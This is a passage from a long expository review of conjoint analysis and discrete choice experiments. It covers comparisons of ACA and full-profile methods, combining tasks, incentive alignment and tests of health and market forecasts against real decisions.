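and *h* is 0.781. The same calculation for full profile gives 0.730, so the gap between the methods grows from about 4 points to about 5. This slightly understates how well both methods identify what people really prefer, because some people make the same mistake twice. If errors are independent and equally likely each time, that happens with about 1 percent of choices, and allowing for it raises the figures to 0.789 and 0.737.

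### The warm-up effect

The hit rate for full profile depended on the order of the tasks. Full-profile ratings predicted 64 percent of choices when people gave them first, but 74 percent when people had already done ACA. ACA predicted 73 percent in either order. In the 1993 article, the researchers confirm that full profile is significantly more accurate after other tasks than before them, and infer that warm-up exercises can improve it.

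A company usually pays for only one of these methods, so the most relevant comparison is between the people who did ACA first and the people who did full profile first. ACA leads by 9 points in that comparison, more than twice the overall gap. But if the company is willing to add a warm-up, it has no reason, based on these figures, to expect ACA to predict better.

ACA did not predict choices any better for the people who started with it, which suggests that they were not simply more careful or easier to predict. It also seems unlikely that a task predicts better just because it comes later in the session, since ACA predicted no better when it came second.

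A more plausible explanation is that people need practice before they can rate whole products well, and that ACA's simpler questions provide it. Someone who starts with full profile has to read five or nine facts about an unfamiliar refrigerator and rate it immediately, without knowing whether the next one will be much better or worse. Her early ratings may reflect how she is learning to use the scale more than what she wants.

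The ACA interview may instead have influenced both the full-profile ratings and the choices. A shopper who has just told a computer that price matters a great deal to her may try to be consistent with that answer in both tasks, so her ratings would predict her choices better. This would raise the hit rate without improving forecasts of what she will buy in a store, where nobody has interviewed her beforehand.

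An earlier experiment suggests that practice can improve predictions of real choices as well as make survey answers more consistent. In 1980, Peter Wright and Mary Ann Kriewall predicted high school students' college choices more accurately when they sent the students materials about the survey in advance and urged them to practise ways of choosing. Students have strong reasons to think carefully about college anyway, so practice may have brought their survey answers closer to their later thinking. A warm-up could be less helpful for predicting purchases that people make with little thought.

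The effect also complicates other comparisons from the same period. Manoj Agarwal and Green reported in 1991 that a separate set of direct ratings predicted better than ACA in a study with six attributes, but everyone in the study had done ACA before giving the direct ratings. If ACA can add 10 points to the hit rate of the task that follows it, the order alone might account for their result.

### Combining the tasks

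By 1993, the researchers had moved from comparing ACA with full profile to asking what each kind of question contributes. They had ACA's direct ratings, its paired comparisons and the full-profile ratings from the same people.

A researcher can combine two sources by putting their partworths on a common scale and taking a weighted average. The 1993 article's main finding is that such combinations consistently predicted better than any one task. Adding the paired comparisons to ACA's direct ratings raised the hit rate significantly. It closed about half the gap between the hit rate of the direct ratings alone and the highest rate the researchers thought possible, given how often people contradicted themselves. When the researchers added the same direct ratings to full profile, ACA no longer predicted better than full profile. The most accurate forecasts used all three sources.

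ACA and full profile predicted equally well once both could use the direct ratings. ACA's lead in the 1991 comparison therefore did not show that comparing pairs measures preferences better than rating whole products does.

The researchers chose the weights for the three-way combination to predict the holdout choices as well as possible. That gives the combination an unfair advantage, because on those same choices it can always do at least as well as the best method in it. If full profile were useless, for example, the researchers could give it a weight of zero. But a combination with equal weights also beat each method used alone, so the adjustable weights do not explain the whole advantage.

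Combining tasks does not always help. Srinivasan and Chan Su Park (1997), in *Surprising Robustness of the Self-Explicated Approach to Customer Preference Structure Measurement*, found that direct ratings alone predicted slightly better than direct ratings combined with full profile, though the difference was not statistically significant.

### Energy cost in the ratings and price in the choices

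Huber and colleagues also found that, within the same session, people gave more weight to energy cost when they rated refrigerators and to purchase price when they chose between them.

Such a difference can make forecasts badly wrong even if every answer is perfectly steady. Suppose that in the ratings, low electricity use is worth 3 points to every shopper and a price of $700 instead of $900 is worth 2, and that in the choices these values are reversed. In the ratings, an efficient $900 model then scores 1 point more than a wasteful $700 model. With a scale of 1, the logit rule predicts that 73 percent of people will choose the efficient model, but only 27 percent do. Interviewing more people would not help, because the error is the same for everyone.

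Some tests would also fail to detect the error. If the efficient model were the cheaper one, both sets of values would favour it, and the forecast would correctly predict the choice. Holdout tasks can reveal the error only if people must choose between a lower price and lower running costs.

The shoppers paid nothing in either the rating or the choice task, so having to pay cannot explain the difference between their ratings and choices. Payment is the usual explanation for why people seem more concerned about price in a store than in a survey. Here, the form of the question must have been at least partly responsible. Huber (1997) later argued that people simplify the two kinds of task differently.

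If direct ratings, paired comparisons and full profile all give energy cost too much weight compared with choices, any average of them will too. To correct this, a researcher would have to include some choices in the estimation, or adjust the weights using choices made by other people.

### Why combinations might predict better

Huber and colleagues thought the success of the three-way combination suggested that each technique "taps a different aspect of the choice process". One can imagine that comparing two refrigerators that differ only in price and electricity use makes a shopper decide how much more she would pay for lower electricity use. Rating full descriptions may show which attributes she notices when there is a lot to read. Rating attributes directly may bring up concerns, such as noise, that she would otherwise forget. If choosing a refrigerator involves all of these, a forecast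 based on only one task will leave some of them out.

But combinations can also predict better than single tasks when all the tasks measure the same thing, as long as each measures it imprecisely. Suppose a shopper truly prefers refrigerator A to B by 0.6 points, and each task measures this difference with an independent random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. One task will identify her true preference 73 percent of the time. The average of two tasks will be right 80 percent of the time, and the average of three 85 percent, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Repeating one task three times would improve accuracy just as much if her errors were independent each time.

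The combinations in the refrigerator study had this advantage because they used more answers per person than any single task did. The two explanations lead to different advice. If each task captures something the others miss, a company should use several kinds of questions, but if combinations only reduce random error, it could get the same benefit more simply by asking more questions of one kind.

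The share forecasts offer some evidence that combining tasks does more than reduce random error. Adding up predictions for hundreds of people already cancels much of that error, so if combining tasks only reduced random error, we would expect it to improve hit rates much more than share forecasts. Huber and colleagues found that the three-way combination did better on both.

This evidence is suggestive at best, because random errors don't cancel completely in share forecasts. Suppose everyone's true advantage for A over B is 1 point, so that the logit rule gives A a share of 73 percent. If a task overstates this advantage by 2 points for half of the people and understates it by 2 points for the other half, the average advantage is still correct. But the rule now gives A a 95 percent chance with the first half and a 27 percent chance with the second, so the predicted share is 61 percent. A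 second task could therefore improve the share forecast just by making such errors smaller.

Other research supports the random-error explanation for at least part of what the direct ratings contribute. Almost everyone prefers to pay less for the same refrigerator. But if a researcher estimates one person's partworths from a few full-profile ratings, the estimates may imply by chance that she would rather pay $900 than $700. Researchers can prevent this by requiring the partworths to follow an order known in advance. Across several studies, this constraint raised the hit rate by an average of nine percentage points for full profile but only two for ACA.

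The difference probably arises because ACA's direct ratings already contain this information. A shopper who rates price levels one by one will rarely put $900 above $700. Adding her direct ratings to full profile would then help much as requiring the right order does, by removing implausible reversals of this kind. In 1992, a team that included Huber and Wittink found that such requirements narrowed the gap between ACA and full profile. This makes it less likely that the gap reflected some aspect of choice that only ACA could measure.

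It is also possible that the tasks have systematic errors that point in opposite directions. Sawtooth Software's *Omitting the "Importance" Question* acknowledges that direct ratings of importance can leave crucial attributes with too little weight in ACA and trivial ones with too much. People who rate full profiles may do the opposite and save effort by looking only at the two or three attributes they care about most. Here is a made-up example in which both errors occur:

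| | Price | Electricity use | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in actual choices | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Weight from direct ratings | 40 | 32 | 28 |
| Weight from full profile | 60 | 28 | 12 |
| Average of the two tasks | 50 | 30 | 20 |

The average is exactly right, although neither task measures anything the other misses. Both measure the same three weights, but one makes them too equal and the other too unequal. Combining the tasks would improve both share forecasts and hit rates, which is the pattern Huber and colleagues observed.

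We know that the tasks differ systematically in some ways. An attribute appears to matter more to people when a survey adds levels between its best and worst ones, such as a price of $800 between $700 and $900, even though the range has not changed. In a 1991 working paper, the same four researchers found that this effect was twice as large in full profile as in ACA. This difference is unlikely to reflect two aspects of how people choose refrigerators, because the researcher decides how many prices to include in the questionnaire.

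### How to tell the explanations apart

The most direct experiment would hold the amount of information constant. One group of shoppers would rate, say, 40 full profiles, while another would rate 20 full profiles and compare 20 pairs. Because a rating and a comparison may not be equally informative, the researcher would also have to measure the precision of each task and adjust the number of questions so that both groups provided the same amount of information. If the mixed questionnaire still predicted choices better, lower random error could not be the reason.

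A researcher could also have people do each task twice, on different days, to see how well its results agree with themselves. Random error lowers the correlation between any two measures. If *r* is the correlation between the results of two tasks, and *a* and *b* are the correlations of each task with its own repetition, then

*r* / √(*ab*)

estimates how closely the tasks would agree if neither had any random error. Suppose that the importance of price in ACA and its importance in full profile have a correlation of 0.6 across shoppers. If each task also has a correlation of only 0.6 with itself, the result is 1, and the two tasks rank shoppers by the same underlying preference. If each has a correlation of 0.9 with itself, the result is 0.67, so the tasks disagree about something that more questions of the same kind would not resolve.

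Such a disagreement would not show whether the tasks capture different aspects of choice or have errors that cancel. To find out, a researcher could try to correct each task separately. If direct ratings are too even, for instance, the researcher could use one group's choices to find a rule for spreading the ratings out, then apply that rule to another group's ratings. If the corrected ratings predicted as well as the combination of tasks did, there would be no reason to think the other tasks had added anything about how people choose.

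The refrigerator study did not include these tests. Its results show that combining tasks can improve predictions, but the results are consistent with all three explanations, and more than one may be true. Random error probably accounts for a good part of the benefit of adding direct ratings to full profile, given how much full profile gains from simple rules about the order of prices. The evidence that each task captures a different aspect of choice is weaker, because it consists mainly of the improved predictions that this idea is meant to explain.

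### Hypothetical choices in the same sitting

The study's most important limitation is that nobody bought a refrigerator. The shoppers made hypothetical holdout choices in the same session as the ratings, so the hit rates are a poor guide to how often either method would predict a purchase. They also read about the same attributes in both tasks, whereas a store might display the price in large type and leave the energy cost on a small label inside the door.

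The comparison between methods might apply to real purchases better than the hit rates do. If advertising and stock shortages make purchases harder to predict, they should do so for both methods. The holdout tasks were also more like full profile than ACA, because they showed complete refrigerators, while ACA's pairs usually describe only a couple of attributes. We might have expected that similarity to favour full profile, but ACA predicted the choices better.

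Still, the ranking could change outside the survey. All 393 people did an ACA interview in the same session as their choices, and the interview may have encouraged some of them to compare refrigerators attribute by attribute when choosing. A buyer who just looks for a familiar brand within her budget does not choose that way. A method that makes people consider nine attributes carefully could therefore predict her purchase badly even if it predicted her survey choices well.

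The study also cannot show which weights she would use there. Choosing a refrigerator from a description resembles buying one more than rating it does, so the greater weight on price in the choices may be the better guide. But if spending her own money made price matter even more to her, the holdout choices would overstate how many people will buy the efficient model, and so would a procedure that predicted those choices perfectly.

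## Later comparisons of procedures and the effect of making answers count

In 1997, V. Srinivasan and Chan Su Park tried to predict which jobs MBA students would choose. Unlike the refrigerator study, their comparison used a decision with real consequences. In their combined method, students first gave direct ratings, which showed which attributes mattered most to each student. The students then rated whole jobs described by only those attributes, and the researchers merged the two sets of answers. The combined method predicted the students' choices no better than direct ratings alone.

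Huber and colleagues, by contrast, had found that combining tasks improved predictions. The results differ possibly because MBA students spend months thinking about salaries, cities and careers, so many of them can tell a researcher how much each one matters. A shopper who last bought a refrigerator twelve years ago may have to work out what matters to her during the interview, and a second kind of question could help.

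### Comparing attributes two at a time

Direct ratings let people call every attribute important. Having them divide 100 points among the attributes forces trade-offs, but this is hard to do sensibly with ten or more. Netzer and Srinivasan (2011), in *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences*, broke the task into smaller ones. The respondent rates the levels of each attribute as usual and ranks the attributes by importance. She then divides 100 points between two attributes at a time. If she gives 75 points to getting the best camera resolution instead of the worst, and 25 to getting the best battery life instead of the worst, resolution is three times as important to her.

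Twelve attributes make 66 possible pairs, so a program selects the most useful ones. It starts with the attributes that the respondent ranked first, in the middle and last. For one person these were resolution, battery life and video recording, with estimated importance of 21.4, 8.5 and 0.7 on a scale where all twelve attributes add up to 100. The program provisionally spaces the other attributes evenly between these values, then calculates the largest possible total error in each gap. Four attributes lay between resolution and battery life. If all four were as important as resolution, or only as important as battery life, the errors would add up to (21.4 − 8.5) × 4/2, or 25.8. For the five attributes between battery life and video recording, the maximum is (8.5 − 0.7) × 5/2, or 19.5. The first gap had the larger possible error, so the program asked next about price, which this person had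 ranked in that gap.

Netzer and Srinivasan tested the method in two experiments, mostly with students. In the first, 151 people judged digital cameras with 12 attributes, and in the second, 189 people judged laptops with 14. Each person used one method and ranked sets of four products, and the researchers tried to predict which product each person ranked first. One rival method, the fast polyhedral method, resembles Adaptive Conjoint Analysis (ACA) but selects its pairs of products differently.

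| | Cameras | Laptops |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive comparisons of attributes | 61% | 54% |
| Fixed comparisons of attributes | not tested | 46% |
| Ordinary direct ratings | 45% | not tested |
| Fast polyhedral method | 44% | not tested |
| ACA | 40% | 46% |

Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. For cameras, the new method achieved 47 percent of the possible improvement over guessing, and ACA achieved 20 percent.

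Much of the benefit came from the ranking. With the ranking and a single comparison of attributes, the hit rate for cameras was already 52 percent. ACA's 21 comparisons of products added nothing to the direct ratings that came before them. Such comparisons had helped considerably in the refrigerator study, but the camera survey had 42 attribute levels, and 21 answers may be too few to improve on direct ratings of each level.

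The camera experiment also tested whether researchers can correct a procedure's errors instead of adding another procedure. Direct ratings produced much more even weights than the new method did, so Netzer and Srinivasan made the large weights larger and the small ones smaller. This did not raise the hit rate, and the same adjustment to ACA's weights did not close its gap with the new method. The older methods must therefore have made other mistakes, such as putting attributes in the wrong order.

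The interview in the refrigerator study might also have influenced the choices it was supposed to predict. In the laptop experiment, people chose both before and after the interview, and the new method was the most accurate both times. Netzer and Srinivasan found no significant difference between the earlier and later choices, which suggests that the interview did not make people much more predictable.

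The new method's lead is less certain for laptops than for cameras. When the researchers reanalysed the laptop data with hierarchical Bayes estimation, ACA's hit rate rose to 51 percent and the new method's to 55 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers were also testing their own method, using hypothetical choices and only 49 to 66 people per group.

### Why the best procedure varies

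The number of attributes probably explains part of the disagreement between studies. A question about battery life is as easy in a survey with 14 attributes as in one with 5, but a complete product description gets harder to take in with each added attribute, and people may cope by ignoring most of it. With few attributes, they can judge whole products, and their judgments may reflect combinations of attributes that separate ratings miss. This is only a tendency, since ACA beat full-profile ratings in the refrigerator study even with five attributes.

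The kind of decision may also matter. Direct ratings predict choices only if people know what matters to them and choose accordingly, which seems more likely for a job than for a snack picked because it looks good at the time. Comparing the job and camera studies cannot show whether this is true because they differ in too many other ways, including the products, the attributes and whether the choices were real.

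### Giving answers consequences

Incentive alignment gives a survey answer a real chance of determining what the respondent gets or pays. *Crossing incentive alignment and adaptive designs in choice-based conjoint* (Sablotny-Wackershauser, Lichters and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on pizza that used the most direct form of incentive alignment. Each participant had €15 to spend. One group answered 17 questions, each time picking one of three meals or none, and then made a final choice from 16 meals. A virtual coin toss decided whether the final choice or one of the 17 questions, drawn at random, would count. If one of the 17 questions counted, the participant received a voucher for the meal she had picked in it and the rest of the €15 in cash.

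If she clicks without reading, she might pick an €11.95 meal with olives, which she hates. If the computer then draws that question, she leaves with an unwanted pizza and €3.05. She doesn't know which answer will count, so she does best to treat each question as if it were the only one. Carrying out all 17 answers would not work as well, because her later answers would depend on the earlier ones. After picking two pizzas, for example, she might not want a third.

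The financial incentive is very small. Each of a participant's 17 answers has a 1 in 34 chance of counting, so a mistake that would cost her €3 if it counted costs her about 9 cents on average. In some other experiments, only one participant in 50 or 500 received anything. If incentive alignment works under those conditions, it is probably because people take a question more seriously when their answer might have real consequences, rather than because they calculate the expected loss. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues found that incentive alignment made people think longer about their answers but did not necessarily make their preferences more consistent.

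### The dinner experiment

Ding, Grewal and Liechty (2005), in *Incentive-aligned conjoint analysis*, compared hypothetical and real choices of Chinese dinners. Two of the study's four groups of 27 diners did choice experiments, one with hypothetical choices and the other knowing that a choice could become real. Afterwards, the diners made a real choice of one of 20 dinners or none. Guessing would predict about 5 percent of these choices correctly. The hypothetical answers predicted 26 percent, and the incentive-aligned answers predicted 48 percent.

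That is a large difference, but it comes from 7 correct predictions in one group and 13 in the other. With groups this small, a 95 percent confidence interval for the improvement runs from slightly below zero to almost 50 percentage points. Ding, Grewal and Liechty also ran an experiment with snacks, with about 30 people per group, and there incentive alignment raised the hit rate only from 13 to 18 percent. The case for incentive alignment therefore depends on the experiments that followed.

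### A mechanism that needs only one real product

The direct procedure requires the researcher to supply any product a respondent might pick. A restaurant can do that, but a company testing many possible versions of a music player usually can't. *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis* (Ding, 2007) introduced a procedure that needs only one real version of the product.

The respondent first does an ordinary choice experiment. The researcher uses her answers to estimate her partworths and calculate the most she would pay for the real version of the player. The researcher then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than that amount, she buys the player at the drawn price. Otherwise she can't buy it.

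Suppose the player is worth $100 to her. If she exaggerates and her answers imply $130, then at a drawn price of $120 she pays $20 more than the player is worth to her. If she understates her interest and her answers imply $70, then at a price of $80 she misses a purchase that would have left her $20 better off. Her answers affect whether she buys but not what she pays, so she has no reason to exaggerate or understate. Telling the truth is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by answering differently as long as the others answer truthfully. It helps if participants don't know which version is real, because otherwise they could answer carelessly about features it lacks.

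Ding tried the procedure on packages built around the iPod, and one participant in 50 received a payout. Participants later chose one of 16 packages or none. The hit rate rose from 17 to 36 percent for the iPod nano and from 21 to 34 percent for the iPod shuffle.

Songting Dong and colleagues introduced a similar procedure in 2010. It uses each person's partworths to rank a hidden list of products and gives her the top-ranked one. Both procedures require respondents to trust a calculation they can't check. An honest respondent might have to buy something she doesn't want because the researcher estimated her partworths badly. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues worry that this "black box" could motivate people less than receiving something they picked.

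### How much incentive alignment helps

Schramm (2025), in *Incentive alignment in conjoint analysis*, tested this worry by combining 134 effect sizes from 34 articles, covering 12,980 participants. Indirect procedures such as Ding's improved predictions at least as much as direct ones did. Overall, incentive alignment raised the hit rate by 12 percent.

The summary of the meta-analysis could mean either 12 percentage points or a relative increase of 12 percent. If a survey would otherwise predict 30 percent of choices correctly, the first would raise that to 42 percent and the second to about 34 percent. Earlier results fit the first reading better. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues list 18 comparisons between hypothetical and incentive-aligned choice experiments, and the median improvement is about 12 percentage points, or 38 percent in relative terms. However, the meta-analysis covers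 many more results, and its average could be lower.

Schramm found larger gains for durable goods and services than for goods that people use up quickly, and larger gains when participants were more likely to receive a payout. Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg's *A new meta-analysis published in Marketing Letters* adds that the gains were larger in adaptive choice experiments. The effect of payout probability makes sense, since participants have more to lose from careless answers when those answers are more likely to count. But researchers can afford to give every participant a pizza and can rarely afford to give everyone a camera, so payout probability and type of product tend to vary together. An experiment that varied the probability for a single product would provide better evidence of its effect.

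### Incentives compared with better questions

A researcher with a limited budget may have to decide whether to spend it on payouts or on a better questionnaire. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues compared incentive alignment with adaptive choice-based conjoint, a longer interview that shouldn't be confused with ACA. Participants first put together their ideal product at given prices. They then say which of several similar products they would consider, and the products they accept compete in a knockout tournament. These are the hit rates, with "real" marking the surveys in which answers could have consequences:

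| Choice to be predicted | Standard, hypothetical | Standard, real | Adaptive, hypothetical | Adaptive, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pizza meals | not tested | 22% | 33% | 49% |
| 12 PlayStation bundles or none | not tested | 49% | 44% | 57% |
| 10 food processors | 19% | 26% | 38% | 41% |
| 6 food processors | 26% | 34% | 39% | 50% |
| 6 food processors or none | 23% | 37% | 35% | 46% |

The adaptive interview with real consequences predicted best every time, though it took the longest. For pizza, the hypothetical adaptive interview predicted better than the standard survey with real consequences, but for PlayStation bundles it predicted worse.

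For food processors, incentive alignment raised the standard survey's hit rate by 7 or 8 percentage points when people had to choose a product, and by 14.5 points when they could choose none. With just over 100 people per group, the smaller gains could be due to chance. We would expect this pattern if hypothetical surveys are worse at predicting whether people will buy at all than which product they will prefer.

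### Music subscriptions five months later

In most of these experiments, the choice researchers tried to predict was part of the study. A survey with real consequences resembles such a choice more than a hypothetical survey does, which may explain some of its advantage. Wlömert and Eggers (2016), in *Predicting New Service Adoption with Conjoint Analysis*, avoided this problem by predicting an ordinary purchase. They surveyed 2,679 music consumers before a new music streaming service launched. Five months after the launch, they asked the same people what they had done.

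Incentive alignment raised the hit rate from 49 to 59 percent, according to the figures in Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues' review. With an average of 478 people per group, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers described a procedure like Ding's to participants but never carried it out, so the improvement must have come from people's belief that their answers could count. Such promises won't work for long if participants learn that researchers don't keep them.

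Wlömert and Eggers also tested a cheaper change to the questionnaire, called dual response. After picking the best option on a menu, respondents answer a separate question about whether they would actually buy it. Dual response also improved predictions, but adding it to incentive alignment did not make them more accurate. Perhaps both work mainly by making people consider whether they want to subscribe at all, so using both adds little. The combination did give the most realistic estimates of what people would pay.

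If most people did not subscribe, the models could have achieved higher hit rates by predicting fewer subscriptions, without getting better at identifying who would subscribe.

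## Tests of choice experiments against real decisions

Wlömert and Eggers had to rely on people's own reports of whether they had subscribed to the new music service. Health researchers can often check what people did in medical records, and many of the decisions they study are yes or no. This makes it easier to combine results from different studies.

*How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018) combined six studies that compared predictions from choice experiments with real decisions. The models correctly predicted the choices of 88 percent of the people who accepted what they were offered (the sensitivity) but only 34 percent of those who declined (the specificity). *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) added four newer studies, which brought the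 figures to 89 and 52 percent.

Suppose a clinic offers a screening test to 200 patients and half of them accept. At the 2025 rates, a model would correctly predict 89 of the 100 acceptances, but it would also predict that 48 of the 100 refusers would accept. The clinic would therefore expect 137 patients (68.5 percent) to accept, when only 100 (50 percent) do.

Predicted acceptances are less reliable when fewer people accept an offer. Quaife and colleagues conclude that a predicted acceptance is more reliable than a predicted refusal, which was true in their studies, where 76 percent of people accepted. In the clinic example, however, only 65 percent of the predicted acceptances are correct (89 of 137), compared with 83 percent of the predicted refusals (52 of 63). When pharmacies in Scotland offered 133 people a check of their heart health, a choice experiment predicted that 109 would accept,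 but only 39 did. The model correctly identified 36 of those 39, but two thirds of its predicted acceptances were wrong.

The pooled figures are also very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 2025 specificity runs from 32 to 72 percent, which in the clinic example means between 28 and 68 false acceptances. For sensitivity it runs from 77 to 95 percent. Specificity in individual studies ranged from 6 to 94 percent, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that about 95 percent of this variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. In some studies, very few people declined. In one on chlamydia screening, only 4 of 111 did, so its specificity of 50 percent means that the model correctly predicted two refusals.

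### A hypothetical decision among the real ones

The specificity of 94 percent comes from a study that did not observe real decisions. De Bekker-Grob, Swait and colleagues (2019), in *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?*, surveyed 1,261 Dutch people aged 60 or over about influenza vaccination and 1,219 people aged 55 to 75 about screening for bowel cancer. They randomly divided each sample among three versions of the questionnaire, with just over 400 people per version. Everyone did 16 choice tasks about vaccines or screening programmes that varied on five attributes, such as effectiveness. Halfway through, they read a description based on the official Dutch leaflet and said whether they would get the vaccine or the screening. The researchers used the 16 tasks to predict this answer.

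This was a holdout task, though a more realistic one than most. De Bekker-Grob and colleagues acknowledged that it was hypothetical and called success on it a minimal requirement for external validity. In *Can Discrete Choice Experiment Technique Predict Real-World Healthcare Decisions?* (2019), ISPOR, the society that publishes the journal, nevertheless presented the study as evidence that choice experiments predict real-world choices. Zhang and colleagues then counted the answers to this task as real decisions.

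The 2019 study makes a considerable difference to the pooled result. One can approximate the published figures by taking the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong predictions in each study, averaging them and converting the average back to a percentage. With all the studies, this gives a sensitivity of 89 percent and a specificity of 52 percent, matching the published figures. Without the 2019 study, it gives 86 and 42 percent. As a check, Zhang and colleagues left out all three studies by de Bekker-Grob's team and got 85 and 39 percent, close to the 2018 results. It is therefore doubtful that choice experiments have become much better at identifying refusers.

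The 2019 study is more informative about what helps a model predict. In the version of the vaccination survey with three options per task, the simplest model gave people's actual answers an average probability of 52 percent. Adding personal characteristics, such as attitude to vaccination and whether the person had been vaccinated the year before, raised this to 82 percent. Estimating each person's general tendency to refuse raised it to 94 percent. Much of the accuracy therefore came from knowing people's habits and general attitudes rather than how they traded effectiveness against side effects. For screening, the best model reached 97 percent, but predicting "yes" for everyone would have reached 93 percent, because that share of people had said yes.

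In *Can healthcare choice be predicted using stated preference data?*, De Bekker-Grob, Donkers and colleagues (2020) compared 377 people's survey answers with whether they actually got vaccinated against influenza. They report that their models predicted 91 percent of the decisions correctly. Stated choices and behaviour did not match for 49 people, or 13 percent. The researchers interviewed people in this group and found that planning, practical barriers and support from others helped to explain the mismatches.

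### Predicting that everyone will do the same

The counts that Zhang and colleagues collected can be used to compare the models with the much simpler forecast that everyone will do whatever most people did. This table leaves out the hypothetical study.

| Decision | People | Accepted | Model correct | Simple forecast correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza vaccination, Netherlands | 377 | 65% | 87% | 65% |
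| Preventive tuberculosis treatment, Canada | 204 | 75% | 83% | 75% |
| Breathing machine for sleep apnoea, France | 138 | 41% | 64% | 59% |
| Mouth device for sleep apnoea, France | 138 | 56% | 62% | 56% |
| Bowel cancer screening, Netherlands | 568 | 92% | 90% | 92% |
| Diabetes lifestyle programme, Netherlands | 54 | 76% | 74% | 76% |
| Hepatitis B vaccination, Netherlands | 247 | 84% | 80% | 84% |
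| Chlamydia screening, UK | 111 | 96% | 81% | 96% |
| Advice on drinking, Thailand | 162 | 27% | 55% | 73% |
| Heart check, Scotland | 133 | 29% | 43% | 71% |

The models did better in only four of the ten comparisons. (The figure for influenza is 87 percent, not 91, because Zhang and colleagues count all 49 mismatches as errors.)

The simple forecast has one unfair advantage over the models, because it uses knowledge of the outcome. Before the Scottish pharmacies offered their heart check, nobody could be sure that most people would decline. But when a service already exists and its uptake is known, a choice experiment is worth using to predict individual decisions only if it predicts them more accurately than the simple forecast. The exception is when one kind of error matters much more than the other, as it may to a clinic that wants to telephone likely refusers.

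### Parents offered a hepatitis B vaccine

In *Consistency between stated and revealed preferences*, Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues (2015) surveyed parents and arranged for them to face a real decision soon afterwards. At the time, the Netherlands offered hepatitis B vaccination only to babies and adults in certain risk groups. The researchers wrote to the parents of 2,000 newborns outside those groups, and 906 returned the questionnaire.

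Each parent compared four pairs of situations. The situations differed, for example, in whether the parents knew the risk of infection, who told them that the vaccine was safe, and whether all or none of their friends had vaccinated their children. After each choice, parents rated on a 10-point scale how certain they were that they would vaccinate in that situation. The researchers treated a rating below 6 as a refusal.

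Four weeks later, they offered the vaccine to parents who had agreed to take part in further research. After another two and a half months, they checked the national vaccination register for the 247 families who had given permission:

| | Vaccinated | Did not vaccinate |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to vaccinate | 191 | 33 |
| Predicted to refuse | 17 | 6 |

The model correctly predicted the decisions of 197 families, or 80 percent. But randomly reassigning the predictions among the families would still have made about 78 percent correct on average, because most predictions and most decisions were "yes". Parents predicted to refuse did so more often than the others, 26 percent of the time compared with 15 percent, but there were only 23 such parents, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

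The survey also produced two forecasts of total uptake. The first counted each of the 247 families as a "yes" if vaccination had the higher utility, and gave 91 percent. The second averaged the predicted probabilities for everyone in the survey, and gave 76 percent, with a confidence interval from 44 to 94. Actual uptake was 84 percent, but it was known only for the 247 families, who viewed vaccination more favourably than the other respondents. Uptake among all respondents might have been closer to 76 percent.

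The researchers had to assume a situation for the parents to make these forecasts, and they assumed that all of the parents' friends vaccinated. Friends had a larger effect than any other attribute, with a difference in utility of 1.4 points between "all" and "none." If a mother has an 80 percent chance of vaccinating when all her friends do, then under the logit rule, she has only a 50 percent chance when none do. The researchers could therefore measure her preferences perfectly and still predict her decision badly if they were wrong about her friends.

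The real offer also differed from the survey because an ethics board required the researchers to tell parents that insurance would cover any harm from the study and to ask them to inform their family doctor. Lambooij and colleagues suspect that this discouraged some parents who had intended to accept.

### Votes on Swiss citizenship

Another way to test a survey is to check whether each attribute affects real decisions as much as it affects survey answers. Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto did this in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (2015). Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Before each vote, residents received a leaflet describing the applicants, with details such as country of origin and education. The researchers compared the referendum results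 with surveys in which Swiss citizens judged imaginary applicants described in the same terms.

The most accurate of the several designs tested showed two applicants side by side. Its estimates of how much each attribute affected an applicant's chances were, on average, within 2 percentage points of the estimates from the real votes. For example, if coming from one country instead of another made rejection 10 points more likely in the referendums, an estimate with a typical error would be about 8 or 12 points.

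The result is impressive, but the real decision was unusually similar to the survey. Many voters probably knew little about the applicants beyond what the leaflet said, and voting cost them nothing. Unlike shoppers, they did not have to find the options or remember to make a choice. The result also concerns the effects of applicants' attributes, not the overall rejection rate. These effects could still match if survey respondents were more generous than voters to every applicant by the same amount.

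### Supermarket sales

Supermarket shoppers don't see every product described in the same terms, as respondents in a choice experiment do. Martin Natter and Markus Feurstein's *Real world performance of choice-based conjoint models* (2002) compares four commercial pricing surveys, covering 43 products, with about two years of weekly sales data from shop scanners. Models that allow for differences in taste, including hierarchical Bayes, usually predict holdout tasks better than models with a single set of partworths for everyone, but in this study they predicted market shares no better.

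Bjorn Arenoe reached a similar conclusion in conference proceedings published by Sawtooth Software (2003). Arenoe analysed ten commercial surveys about products such as shampoo and detergent in 28 ways and compared the predicted shares with real ones. Compared with a single set of partworths, hierarchical Bayes significantly reduced the mean absolute error in two surveys and increased it in three. The average error ranged from about 2 to 6 percentage points across surveys. Errors of this size are large when there are many products. In one survey with 20 fabric softeners, the average share can be no more than 5 percent, and the typical error was 4 points.

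A simple correction for how many shops stock each product helped much more than the choice of statistical method. For example, a survey might give three shampoos shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, when only 40 percent of shops stock the first and all of them stock the other two. Multiplying each share by the proportion of shops that stock the product gives 20, 30 and 20, which rescale to 29, 43 and 29 percent. Arenoe also gave more weight to shops with higher sales. The correction significantly reduced the error in nine of the ten surveys, by about half a point in a typical survey and by 6 points in one of dishwashing detergent in Mexico.

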